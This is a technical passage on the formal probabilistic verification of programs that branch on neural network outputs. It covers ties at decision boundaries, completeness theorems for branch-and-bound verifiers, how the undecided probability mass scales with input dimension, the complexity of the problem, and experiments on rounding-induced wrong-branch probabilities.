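| x1 + x2 − 1 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0 | 0 | 0 | just over 0.5 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), two neurons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sigmoid(x) − sigmoid(x), two neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sigmoid networks are analytic functions, which are zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, so they can tie on a region of positive probability only if they tie everywhere. *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Set* (2026) bounds how much probability can lie close to the boundary for a class of activation functions that includes the sigmoid.

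### What three verifiers guarantee

GuBPI's theorem covers a whole program, including its weights and results. The theorems about neural network verifiers cover only the probability that g is positive (or nonnegative) for a random input. A program analysis needs more than that because, in the braking program, a box on which the car always brakes may still contain both crashes and safe stops, and the box must be split further to separate them.

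Boetius and colleagues aim to prove or disprove statements about such probabilities, for instance that a network recommends hiring one group at least 80% as often as another. They prove that their method always reaches an answer if the probability that g = 0 is zero for every margin involved and the quantity in the statement is not exactly at its threshold. If the true ratio were exactly 80%, the bounds would approach 80% from both sides, but the method would never reach an answer.

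The theorem also requires the method to use convergent bounds on g, eventually process every box with positive probability, and keep cutting every side. Without the last condition, an analysis of the unit square could cut only x1, producing ever thinner vertical strips. The diagonal crosses all of them, so the undecided mass would stay at 1.

Always cutting the longest side avoids this problem, and always choosing the most probable boxes ensures that each box is eventually chosen, since the pieces of the others keep losing probability. The paper's experiments instead use a rule called BaBSB, which picks the side to cut by estimating how much each possible cut would improve the bounds. BaBSB performed best in practice, but the theorem does not cover it. Cutting the longest side on every k-th cut restores the guarantee, with comparable performance.

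Boetius and colleagues call their conditions "mildly restrictive", partly because one can replace the requirement g ≥ 0 with g ≥ ε for some tiny ε. The network has only finitely many flat regions, so there are arbitrarily small values of ε that g takes with probability zero. This replacement restores convergence, but it can change the answer considerably. In the example with ReLU(x − 0.5), the probability that g ≥ 0 is 1, while the probability that g ≥ ε is 0.5 − ε. The second probability is still a valid lower bound for the first. But if the program gives ties to class A, the shifted margin describes a different program, in which ties go to B. Their method would not need the shift here, since it counts a box as satisfying g ≥ 0 once the lower bound on g reaches zero.

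Li and colleagues state a termination theorem with no condition on ties. They argue that the volume of the undecided boxes converges to zero, so their total probability falls below the chosen threshold after finitely many steps, and they refer to the standard proof for methods of this kind. The two sigmoid neurons are a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The safety property "the difference of the scores is at least zero" holds for every input, but CROWN's lower bound is negative on every box, so the undecided mass never falls and the method never stops. Assuming that the boundary has measure zero would rule out this counterexample. The proof would also have to show that the cuts, which the method fits to random samples, eventually shrink every side of every undecided box.

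Splitting also cannot remove the small probability mass outside the starting box. Li and colleagues' box, for example, holds more than 99.999% of the probability. Their upper bound counts everything outside the box as possibly safe, and their lower bound leaves it out. The interval is therefore sound, but its width is the undecided mass plus the mass outside the box, which can exceed the threshold by up to 0.001 percentage points.

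*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids ties and limits by splitting on hidden neurons instead of inputs. It picks a ReLU whose input z can have either sign and considers the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. A network has finitely many neurons, so after finitely many splits every ReLU is linear in every case. The linear bounds then equal the network's output, and the lower and upper bounds on the probability coincide.

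The braking network has one hidden neuron, so it needs only one split, at 10 m/s. The margin is exactly 10 − d below that speed and 2v − d − 10 above it. The car brakes on a region of area 100 below 10 m/s and 600 above it, out of a total of 1,800, so the braking probability is exactly 7/18, or about 38.9%. Splitting into boxes would only approach this number, because part of the boundary is slanted.

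The method also handles the ReLU tie. The margin is x − 0.5 for x ≥ 0.5 and 0 for x < 0.5, so the probability that g > 0 is exactly 0.5. A probability exactly at the threshold is not a problem either, because the method eventually computes the exact value. The theorem applies to ReLU networks, and Wang and Tsiotras say the proof extends to other piecewise-linear activations. It does not extend to the sigmoid, because no finite number of splits can make the sigmoid linear.

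The drawback of this guarantee is that the pieces are now polytopes, whose probabilities are usually much harder to compute than those of boxes. Wang and Tsiotras' theorem assumes that these probabilities are available, but their implementation estimates them by random sampling. Its results are therefore statistical, with a reported confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems, even though the theorem is about sound bounds.

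### No limit on the number of steps

A completeness theorem gives the limit of the probability interval, but not how many splits are needed to approach it. Suppose the guard is s − s − c ≤ 0, with c = 0.000001 and s uniform on [0, 1]. The margin is −c everywhere, so there are no ties, and interval arithmetic converges. However, interval arithmetic decides a box only if the box's width is at most c. After repeated halving into 524,288 equal boxes, every box is still undecided, and the probability interval is as wide as it was at the start. One more round of halving decides them all. A smaller c can require more splits, so no fixed number is enough for every program that the theorem covers.

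The number of combinations of cases that BaB-prob may have to check is limited, but the limit is of little practical use. The smallest network in its tests on handwritten digits has 512 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2^512 combinations, or more than 10^154. Most problems need far fewer, but some still take too long. On the largest convolutional network that Wang and Tsiotras trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the better of their two variants settled a third of the test problems within the two-minute time limit.

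## How fast the undecided mass shrinks

No fixed number of splits is enough for every program, but the rate at which the undecided mass shrinks is easy to calculate for a particular boundary. On the unit square with g = x1 + x2 − 1, a grid of boxes with side h has 1/h boxes on the diagonal. Each has probability h², so the undecided mass is h. Halving the sides doubles the number of undecided boxes and halves their total mass. If the two branches give the event fixed probabilities, the width of the probability interval also halves.

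A smooth boundary in d dimensions is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, so it cuts about c/h^(d−1) boxes of side h, for some constant c. Each box has volume h^d, so the cut boxes have a total mass of about c × h under a uniform distribution. This mass is proportional to h in every dimension, but the number of cut boxes grows faster in higher dimensions as h shrinks. Halving every side of a cut box produces 2^d pieces, and the boundary cuts about half of them. Each halving of the undecided mass therefore multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2^(d−1), which is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 256 for nine. Reducing the undecided mass from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the number of boxes by 100 with two inputs, 10^8 with five and 10^16 with nine.

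These figures assume that the boundary depends on every input. If it depends only on x1, the analysis can cut along x1 alone, and each cut halves the undecided mass and leaves it in a single slab. The rule that guarantees completeness is to always cut the longest side, but it would waste most of its splits here, because a cut along any other input doubles the number of undecided boxes without deciding anything.

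Curvature has little effect on the rate once the boxes are small. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula for the volume of all points within a distance ε of a smooth surface. If ε is small enough that this layer does not overlap itself, the volume is 2ε times the surface's area, plus curvature terms of order ε³ and higher.

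### Orientation and dimension

The constant c depends on the boundary's area and direction. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary. A box of side h has width h × (|n1| + … + |nd|) along n, and the boundary cuts the box if it passes within half that width of the center. The sum is 1 for a boundary perpendicular to one axis and √d for a diagonal boundary, where all components of n are equal in size.

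This rule gives an average over the possible positions of the grid. The diagonal of the unit square cut fewer boxes than average because it ran through their corners. Moving the boundary to x1 + x2 = 1.05 raises the number of cut boxes from 10 to 19, as the rule predicts.

Now let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians, with the boundary passing through the origin and boxes of side 0.1. A boundary perpendicular to one axis lies within a slab 0.1 wide. The Gaussian density at zero is about 0.4, so the slab has a mass of about 0.04 in any dimension. For a diagonal boundary, the cut boxes have centers within h√d/2 of it, and their mass is about

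2Φ(h√d/2) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a randomly oriented boundary, |n1| + … + |nd| is typically about 0.8√d, so its mass is closer to the diagonal case.

| Inputs | Perpendicular to an axis | Typical orientation | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
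| 784 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The last row has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. With that many inputs, the undecided mass is not yet proportional to h. Boxes of side 0.05 would still leave 52% undecided for the diagonal boundary, and reaching 4% would take sides of about 0.0036. Even the first halving is infeasible, because halving all 784 sides of one box produces about 10^236 smaller boxes.

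### The least mass a boundary can have near it

A different boundary might have less mass nearby, but for Gaussian inputs there is an exact lower limit. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits to Sudakov and Tsirelson. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states that if a set has probability Φ(a), adding all points within a distance r of it raises the probability to at least Φ(a + r). If two classes are equally likely, then a = 0 for each, and a probability mass of at least Φ(r) − 1/2 from the other class lies within r of it. So at least 2Φ(r) − 1 of the total mass lies within r of the boundary, whatever its shape. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary, attain this minimum.

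For r = 1.4 the limit is 84%. In 784 dimensions, 1.4 is also the distance from the center of a box of side 0.1 to its corners. The perpendicular boundary still leaves only 4% of the mass undecided, because a box reaches 1.4 from its center only toward its corners, and just 0.05 toward the middle of a face. The undecided mass therefore depends on more than ordinary distance to the boundary.

For small boxes, the inequality gives a lower limit. Each box extends at least h in every direction, and at least about 0.8r of the mass lies within a small distance r of a boundary between equally likely classes. The boxes cut by the boundary therefore have a mass of at least 0.4h on average over grid positions, and the perpendicular boundary attains this minimum. The limit is lower when one class is rare. For a class with a probability of 1%, it is about 0.027h, or 0.27% of the mass for boxes of side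 0.1.

The same boundary is optimal for some other distributions. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) quotes a theorem for independent inputs that share a symmetric distribution with tails at least about as thin as a Gaussian's. Under these conditions, a half-space perpendicular to an axis has the least mass per unit of distance at its boundary of any set with probability one half. Uniform inputs meet these conditions, so for small boxes on the unit cube, the average mass of the cut boxes is at least h.

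### Loose bounds and the margin condition

All of these figures count only boxes that the boundary really cuts, but loose bounds leave other boxes undecided too. Suppose g varies by at most L × h on a box of side h, and each computed bound overshoots the true range by at most K × h^p. If the computed interval includes zero, the true range must come within K × h^p of zero. Every other value of g on the box differs from that one by at most L × h, so the whole undecided box lies where

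|g| ≤ L h + K h^p.

The remaining question is how much probability there is at small margins. Statisticians have a standard condition of this kind, which Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use to prove how quickly a classifier can learn from data. They write η(x) for the true probability that an input x belongs to class 1, and assume that

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0.

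When α = 0, this condition imposes no restriction. A larger α means that fewer inputs have η close to 1/2, and α = ∞ means that η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

The version needed here replaces η − 1/2, a property of the data, with g, a property of the trained network:

P(|g| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α.

It also drops the "0 <", because exact ties can leave boxes undecided. If ties have positive probability, no α above zero works. Otherwise, combining the two inequalities gives

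undecided mass ≤ C (L h + K h^p)^α.

When α = 1, halving h at least halves this bound, so looseness in the bounds changes only the constant factor. When α = 1/2, the box side must shrink to about a quarter of its length to halve the bound.

For a ReLU network without ties, α = 1 always works if the inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region. The network is linear on each of finitely many pieces, and on a piece where g has nonzero slope, the inputs with |g| ≤ t form a layer no thicker than 2t divided by the slope. The constant C adds up the pieces' contributions and can be very large. For the earlier guard s − s − 0.000001 ≤ 0, C is 1,000,000, so the exponent alone may be a poor guide to how many splits are needed.

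The steepness of the margin g at the boundary matters only relative to its steepest slope elsewhere and to the looseness of the bounds. For example, multiplying all scores by ten makes g ten times as steep but leaves the program unchanged. It divides C by ten and multiplies L and K by ten, so with α = 1 the bound stays the same.

The braking program shows how a constant factor in the looseness of the bounds affects the number of boxes. Below 10 m/s, interval arithmetic gives a range for g that is five times as wide as the true one, so the layer of undecided boxes around the boundary is about five times as thick as with exact bounds. Reaching the same undecided mass requires boxes with sides one fifth as long, and therefore 25 times as many undecided boxes. In d dimensions the factor would be 5^d, or about two million for nine inputs.

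Linear bounds add less undecided mass as the boxes shrink. They overshoot only on boxes where a ReLU switches between its two linear parts, by an amount proportional to h. The surfaces where neurons switch usually cross the decision boundary rather than run along it, so the fraction of boundary boxes containing a crossing is proportional to h. The extra undecided mass then shrinks like h², faster than the mass of the boxes the boundary cuts. This rate holds only once the boxes are small compared with the network's linear pieces, and a large network may have far too many pieces to make the boxes that small.

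### Flat and crinkled boundaries

A margin that is nearly flat where it crosses zero slows refinement. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and g = (x − 0.5)³, which the program computes in expanded form as x³ − 1.5x² + 0.75x − 0.125. Then |g| ≤ t holds on an interval of length 2t^(1/3), so α is only 1/3. Interval arithmetic on the expanded form, with each power as a built-in operation, has an overshoot proportional to h. With 1,000 boxes, about 230 are undecided, although the boundary is a single point and cuts at most one box. Halving the undecided mass from 23% to 11.5% takes 8,000 boxes, whereas halving it at a steep boundary would take only 2,000. If the overshoot shrank like h² instead, the undecided mass would shrink like h^(2/3), and halving it would take about 2.8 times as many boxes.

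The boundary can also be rough. García and Petersen (2025), in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, describe a boundary as a graph, with one input given as a function b of the others. They allow b to change between two points by up to a constant times the distance between them raised to the power a, with a between 0 and 1. For a = 1, this excludes jumps and infinitely steep parts. For a = 1/2, the boundary can rise or fall by an amount proportional to √h within a column of boxes of side h, so the boxes it cuts can have a total mass of order √h. Halving that mass requires boxes a quarter as wide.

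Fractal boundaries are an extreme case, familiar from systems that can settle into several long-run behaviors. In these systems, the boundary separates starting states that lead to different behaviors. *Ubiquity of Uncertainty in Neuron Systems* (2025) measures an exponent u such that, given an error of ε, the fraction of starting states with an uncertain outcome shrinks like ε^u. A smooth boundary has u = 1, while a fractal boundary in n dimensions has u below 1 and dimension n − u. All five nerve-cell models studied had fractal boundaries.

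*Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports a boundary of dimension 3.82 in a four-dimensional space, so u is 0.18. Halving the uncertain fraction requires an error about 47 times smaller. An analysis with boxes would then have about 2.4 million times as many undecided boxes, compared with eight times as many for a smooth boundary.

A single ReLU network cannot have a fractal boundary, because its boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces (apart from ties). But at the box sizes an analysis can reach in practice, a boundary with very many small folds may behave like a fractal. This is more likely in programs with loops, because the neuron models get their fractal boundaries by applying the same map repeatedly.

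### The cluster effect in global optimization

Researchers in global optimization met a similar problem decades ago. Their algorithms search for the minimum of a function by splitting boxes, bounding the function on each, and discarding a box when its lower bound is above the best value found so far. Du and Kearfott (1994), in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, explain why these algorithms cannot discard many small boxes near the minimum.

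Close to a typical minimum, a function rises with the square of the distance. A box n boxes away from the minimum is higher by at least λ(nh)²/2, where λ is the smallest curvature there. The algorithm can discard the box once this exceeds the overshoot K × h^p, so the remaining boxes have

n ≤ √(2K/λ) × h^((p−2)/2).

If the overshoot is proportional to h (p = 1), this distance, counted in boxes, grows like 1/√h. With p = 2 it stays constant. Du and Kearfott tested both cases on (x1 + 1)² + (x2 − 1)². For p = 1 they used interval arithmetic on a formula that repeats each variable, and for p = 2 a formula based on the derivative. These are the numbers of boxes left at the end:

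| Largest box side allowed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 119 | 236 | 467 | 927 | 1,057 |
| p = 2 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

Except in the last step, halving the box side nearly doubles the first count, as the theory predicts for two dimensions.

At a decision boundary where g has slope s, the margin grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square. A box n boxes away has a margin of about s × n × h, so it stays undecided only if n is at most about (K/s) × h^(p−1). With p = 1 this is a constant number of layers, so loose bounds usually increase the undecided mass near a decision boundary by only a constant factor. If g has zero slope at the boundary, the growth that Du and Kearfott found returns. The cluster of 230 undecided boxes around a single point with the cubic margin is an example.

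In an example close to the classifier case, Jaulin (2023), in *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions to build efficient contractors*, finds all positions in a plane whose distances to two fixed points differ by between 3 and 5, a calculation used to locate sound sources. With the exact range of this difference, the method splits only boxes that the set's boundary cuts and produces 52,779 boxes at an accuracy of 0.01. Standard interval arithmetic produces 238,853, about 4.5 times as many, and takes about ten times as long. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (2017) shows that clusters can also form where a constraint is nearly satisfied, which resembles a margin close to zero.

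The constant K matters more as the dimension grows. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, study p = 2 with the minimum at the center of a box. If K is at most λ/8, one box covers the region that the algorithm cannot discard. If K is between λ/8 and λ/4, their upper limit is 1 + 2n boxes for n variables, and if K is above 9λ/4, the limit grows exponentially with n. So two kinds of bounds that converge at the same rate can require very different amounts of work.

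### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The growth with dimension comes partly from the problem itself, not only from the use of boxes. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property, with each input rounded to a fixed number of digits, is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Dividing this count by the number of all inputs gives the probability of a violation under a uniform distribution.

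The proof starts from logical formulas with true-or-false variables. Earlier work showed how to build a network from such a formula so that the network has a violating input exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. Marzari and colleagues show that this construction matches each satisfying assignment with exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violating inputs would therefore also count satisfying assignments quickly, and counting satisfying assignments is a standard #P-complete problem. A formula with 50 variables has about 10^15 possible assignments.

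Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input, and halves the box if it contains both. With a complete verifier, these checks are exact, so the algorithm splits only boxes that contain both kinds of input. For a small network with two inputs, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points. They report that this approach is intractable for even moderately large networks, and they propose a randomized method with a statistical guarantee.

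Boetius and colleagues point out that bounding probabilities for general input distributions must be at least as hard, but that it is not yet known which of these problems can be solved in practice. The theorem concerns the exact count, whereas a user may be satisfied with an interval of width 0.01. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, with one input per variable, so the proof does not show that the problem is hard for networks with two or five inputs. It also does not show that training produces networks like these.

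### Measurements on trained networks

Whether trained networks are easier depends partly on how much mass lies near their boundaries. Burfitt and colleagues estimate this mass by drawing random inputs and checking whether a one-step gradient-sign attack finds a different label within ε. They measure distance by the largest change in any single input coordinate. This distance suits an analysis with boxes, because a box of side h touches the boundary exactly when the boundary is within h/2 of the box's center. Their measurement with ε = h/2 therefore approximates the undecided mass that exact bounds would leave.

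The experiments used networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the share of neurons switched off at random during training. Among convolutional networks, the more accurate ones had less volume near the boundary. For fully connected networks, the relation was less stable and depended on the dataset. The estimates are too low whenever the attack misses a nearby boundary, so they cannot replace sound bounds. The results still suggest that training a network well may also make it easier to analyze.

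The input distribution matters just as much. García and Petersen assume that the mass within ε of the boundary is at most C × ε^γ. A cut box lies within h√d of the boundary, so the mass of the cut boxes is at most C × (h√d)^γ, however steep or flat g is. If an empty gap separates the classes, the cut boxes have no mass once they are small enough. A program that draws its inputs uniformly, like the braking program, has no such gap. García and Petersen found strong margins between some classes of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and weaker ones in CIFAR-10. They used support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, so the boundary of a deep network could run closer to the data.

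In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images were from the decision boundaries of deep networks. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next and usually stayed small in directions between them. The boundary is therefore close to a typical image in many directions at once, so splitting along a few of them would not be enough to avoid it.

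Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The training method affected the boundary much more than the architecture or the accuracy did. *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which such training brought the boundary close to the isoperimetric limit, making it almost flat locally, like the edge of a half-space. Thin spikes would be the opposite case, since they have little volume but a large surface.

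Boxes would still be intractable for images even if the decision boundary were perfectly flat. With standard Gaussian inputs in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a flat boundary through the origin with a typical orientation would leave about 97% of the mass undecided at a box side of 0.1.

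## Experiments on whole programs with numerical branches

Rounding can also send a program down the wrong branch near a decision boundary. For example, a controller that raises an alarm when a computed number is at most zero may raise it wrongly if the exact number is 0.001 but the hardware computes −0.001. Lohar, Darulova and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Choice in the Presence of Numerical Uncertainties*, bound how often this happens. To their knowledge, theirs is the first sound analysis of the problem.

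The experiments compare the program as executed with an ideal version that computes with real numbers. The wrong-path probability is the probability, over the random inputs, that the two versions take different branches. Let t be the threshold in the program's test and e a sound bound on the numerical error. The branches can differ only when the ideal result lies in the critical interval [t − e, t + e], so the probability of that interval is a sound upper bound on the wrong-path probability. For a classifier, the threshold is zero and the result is the margin g, so the bound is P(|g| ≤ e), which the margin condition limits.

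With a bound on the wrong-path probability, we can extend results about the ideal program to the executed program. Suppose an event has a probability between 0.515 and 0.585 in the ideal program, and the wrong-path probability is at most 0.01. Then the event has a probability between 0.505 and 0.595 in the executed program, provided that rounding affects only the choice of branch.

### Discarding boxes that cannot reach the critical interval

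The main example is a nonlinear controller with three inputs, each uniform on [−15, 15]:

```
res = -x1*x2 - 2*x2*x3 - x1 - x3
if res <= 0: raise_alarm()
```

An existing tool, Daisy, bounds the rounding error at about 0.204 for 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic, so the task is to bound the probability that res lies between −0.204 and 0.204.

Lohar and colleagues first tried exact inference, in which the solver PSI derives a formula for the probability and Mathematica evaluates it. With ten minutes allowed for each tool, this method gave no answer for the controller. It gave answers for only seven of the 17 programs in this test, and all seven have a single input.

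Their other starting point was a static analysis that pushes approximate distributions through the program. It represents each quantity by a Dempster-Shafer structure, a list of intervals with a probability attached to each. The quantity falls in a given interval with the stated probability, but it could be anywhere inside. For example, let X and Y be independent and uniform on [0, 2], and describe each by the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] with probability 1/2. Adding every pair of intervals and multiplying their probabilities gives this structure for X + Y:

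- [0, 2] with probability 1/4
- [1, 3] with probability 1/2
- [2, 4] with probability 1/4

If the critical interval is [3.4, 3.6], only [2, 4] overlaps it, so the bound is 1/4, while the true probability is 0.025. If X and Y are not known to be independent, the analysis has to allow for the two always being high together, and the bound rises to 1/2. A linear program finds this worst case.

To track dependence, the method combines these structures with affine forms, which write each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms. In an affine form, x − x cancels to zero. A product such as x1*x2 isn't linear, so the method approximates it and adds a new noise term for the remainder. On the controller, this analysis took 0.63 seconds and returned a useless bound of 1, because the intervals had grown so wide that all of them touched the critical interval.

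The combined method first narrows down the inputs:

1. It cuts the range of each input into equal pieces, which divides the input space into boxes.
2. For each box, it asks an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all hold at once) whether any input in the box gives a result in the critical interval. It discards the box if the solver proves that none does. If the solver has no answer within a second, the box stays.
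3. It runs the static analysis on each remaining box, and adds up the probabilities of the result intervals that touch the critical interval.
4. It multiplies each sum by the probability of its box and adds the products.

Splitting each of the controller's inputs into 20 pieces gives 8,000 boxes. The solver discards 87% of them, and the static analysis of the rest brings the bound to 0.0706. The whole computation takes 155 seconds.

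Most of the improvement comes from discarding boxes. Counting each remaining box in full, without any static analysis, gives a bound of 0.0799 on a finer grid of up to 32,000 boxes, or 31 pieces per input. The same count would give about 0.13 on the grid of 8,000 boxes, which has 20 pieces per input. The remaining mass therefore shrinks at close to the rate expected for a smooth boundary.

The balance changes with more inputs. The table compares the controller's bounds for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with those of a linear train controller that has nine inputs.

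| Method | Nonlinear controller, 3 inputs | Train controller, 9 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 1 | 0.204 |
| Discarding alone, up to 32,000 boxes | 0.0799 | 0.855 |
| Both, up to 8,000 boxes | 0.0706 | 0.420 |

For nine inputs, 32,000 boxes allow only three pieces per input, and 85% of the boxes can reach the critical interval. The static analysis does better without splitting because affine forms represent a linear controller exactly, and it takes only 1.3 seconds. Splitting the most influential inputs more finely improved the combined bound to 0.283, which is still worse than not splitting.

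### Boxes much wider than the critical interval

The controller is simple enough to check how loose the published bound of 0.0706 is. For a fixed x2, the result is −(x2 + 1)x1 − (2x2 + 1)x3, a sum of two independent uniform variables. Averaged over x2, its probability density at zero is about 0.0056. The critical interval for 16-bit arithmetic is 0.41 wide, so its probability is about 0.0023. The published bound is about 30 times as large, even though it is for 32-bit floats, whose rounding errors are much smaller.

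This happens because the boxes are large. Each side is 1.5 long, and the result typically varies by tens within one box, so a critical interval of width 0.41 hardly differs from the single value zero. The method in effect measures the probability mass of the boxes that the decision boundary cuts, which depends on the grid, not on the rounding error.

Lohar and colleagues concede that, for most of their programs, the bound hardly responds to the size of the critical interval, and they call this a fundamental limitation of their approach. When the controller's threshold is moved to where the result is less likely to fall, the bound is 0.00635 for 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic and 0.00628 for 32-bit floats. Exact inference shows that precision can have a large effect on the probability, which falls from 955 in a million to 0.76 in a million for "sine", a program that approximates the sine function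 with a polynomial.

The exception is bspline2, an image-processing function with one input. All 8,000 pieces go to that input, so they are narrower than the 16-bit critical interval. The bound is 0.00138, compared with an exact value of 0.00132. For 32-bit floats, the critical interval is again narrower than the pieces, and the bound is 57 times the exact value.

The next table compares both answers, in chances per million, for the seven programs that exact inference could solve. The comparison uses uniform inputs, 32-bit floats and a threshold in a region where results are common.

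| Program | Exact | Bound | Bound ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| sine | 0.76 | 64 | 85 |
| bspline2 | 2.2 | 172 | 77 |
| sineOrder3 | 1.9 | 123 | 65 |
| sqroot | 8.7 | 94 | 11 |
| bspline1 | 2.5 | 20 | 8 |
| bspline0 | 10.5 | 61 | 6 |
| bspline3 | 1.5 | 8 | 5 |

Lohar and colleagues describe the two sets of results as quite close. That is fair in absolute terms, since no bound is off by more than 0.0002, and for many purposes it is enough to prove that the probability of taking the wrong branch is below 1 in 5,000. But the bound for "sine" is too loose to prove a probability below one in a million. With 32,000 boxes, discarding alone gives "sine" a bound of exactly 1/32,000, because a single box survives. Reaching the exact value by splitting into equal boxes would take about 1.3 million of them.

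They also trained a linear support vector classifier on the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements with four inputs and three classes, and analyzed each class's score separately. The bounds on the wrong-path probability are 0.057, 0.057 and 0.094, and each took 5 to 6.5 minutes to compute. Allowing any dependence between the inputs raises the bounds to between 0.087 and 0.158. A neural network with two hidden neurons, trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, has a bound of 0.138 when one input is held constant.

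These numbers probably depend little on rounding. With four inputs, 8,000 boxes allow only about nine pieces per input, and a flat boundary cuts many such boxes. Moving the flower classifier from 32-bit floats to much coarser 16-bit arithmetic raises its largest bound only from 0.0937 to 0.0950. A bound of 9% therefore does not mean that the deployed classifier picks the wrong branch anywhere near 9% of the time.

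The method is also not fully rigorous, because its linear program solver uses floating-point arithmetic, which doesn't guarantee correct answers. Lohar and colleagues kept the solver because it is fast and its errors are many orders of magnitude smaller than the probabilities they compute.

### GuBPI on branching programs

Beutner and colleagues tested GuBPI on programs whose branches depend on random draws, but none of these programs branches on a neural network's output. When the guards are linear, GuBPI's direct volume computation leaves no undecided mass.

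The first set of tests has 18 questions about ten programs, which an earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues could already handle. GuBPI's intervals are at most 0.0002 wide for 14 of the questions. The other four concern one program, for which the widest interval is [0.868, 0.967]. The earlier tool's interval for the same question is [0.440, 3.096], and its narrowest interval for any of the 18 questions is 0.0056 wide. GuBPI is usually slower. It takes from 0.2 seconds to about two minutes, while the earlier tool never takes much more than ten seconds.

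For three of the questions, Beutner and colleagues report that the two tools give contradictory results. In one case the earlier tool returns [0.5515, 0.5632] and GuBPI returns [0.0003, 0.0004]. Both methods have soundness proofs, so at least one tool must have a bug or have computed the answer to a different question. Soundness proofs for the methods evidently don't rule out errors in the code. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

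The earlier tool handles programs with many conditionals better. It examines only some of the paths and adds the probability of the rest to its upper bound. GuBPI cannot do this, because it allows unbounded weights. GuBPI also accepts nonuniform draws and nonlinear guards, which the earlier tool does not.

Programs with continuous results and unbounded loops took longer. One models a walk that steps left if a uniform draw is below 1/2, steps right otherwise, and stops on crossing a threshold. GuBPI took 167 seconds to bound the distribution of the total distance. Beutner and colleagues also found that some of the examples that come with PSI cut loops off after a fixed number of iterations. The exact solution of one such program has a spike at 10 only because the loop stops there. GuBPI's bounds for the unlimited loop show that the cutoff changes the answer considerably.

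The lost pedestrian was the hardest case. GuBPI took 84 minutes to rule out the wrong histogram, which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had produced from 10,000 samples. Drawing those samples in a system called Pyro had taken about an hour.

The standard statistical check is simulation-based calibration. It draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the sampler on those data, and tests whether the true parameters rank among the samples as they should. On the pedestrian program, it was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and Beutner and colleagues estimate that a conclusive run would take more than 300.

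GuBPI becomes slower than calibration as the dimension grows. For a mixture of two Gaussians in one dimension, another program on which Pyro's sampler fails, GuBPI takes 39 seconds and calibration takes an hour. In two dimensions, GuBPI takes four hours, about 370 times as long as in one dimension, and calibration takes an hour and a half. GuBPI splits the range of every draw, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of draws.

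A neural network in a guard would make the analysis harder, because the shortcut for linear guards applies only where the network is linear. To use it, GuBPI would have to treat each ReLU as a separate conditional, and every neuron could double the number of paths. Treating the network as a single built-in function would avoid the extra paths, but GuBPI could then no longer compute exact volumes and would again need boxes along the boundary.

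Few later tools give guaranteed bounds for programs that branch on continuous values. The 2024 method by Zaiser and colleagues does not support continuous distributions, so it could not analyze the braking program. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* supports them and bounds recursive programs with polynomials instead of unrolling them, which avoids the explosion in the number of paths. It reports better results than GuBPI on various benchmarks. The method of D'Argenio and colleagues handles continuous draws only for timers.

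### Rounding in deployed networks

For trained networks of realistic size, the evidence on rounding comes from searches for wrong labels, not from probability bounds. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked an exact verifier, which proves that no small change to an image alters its label. They darkened a verified image step by step until the proof only just succeeded. Some image within the permitted change then had a margin barely above zero. They added tiny random changes to that image until the deployed network gave it another label.

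They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the proof. All five implementations failed in some cases, and the one with the largest rounding errors failed in half of its cases. The five round differently, so a network with fixed weights has a slightly different decision boundary on each.

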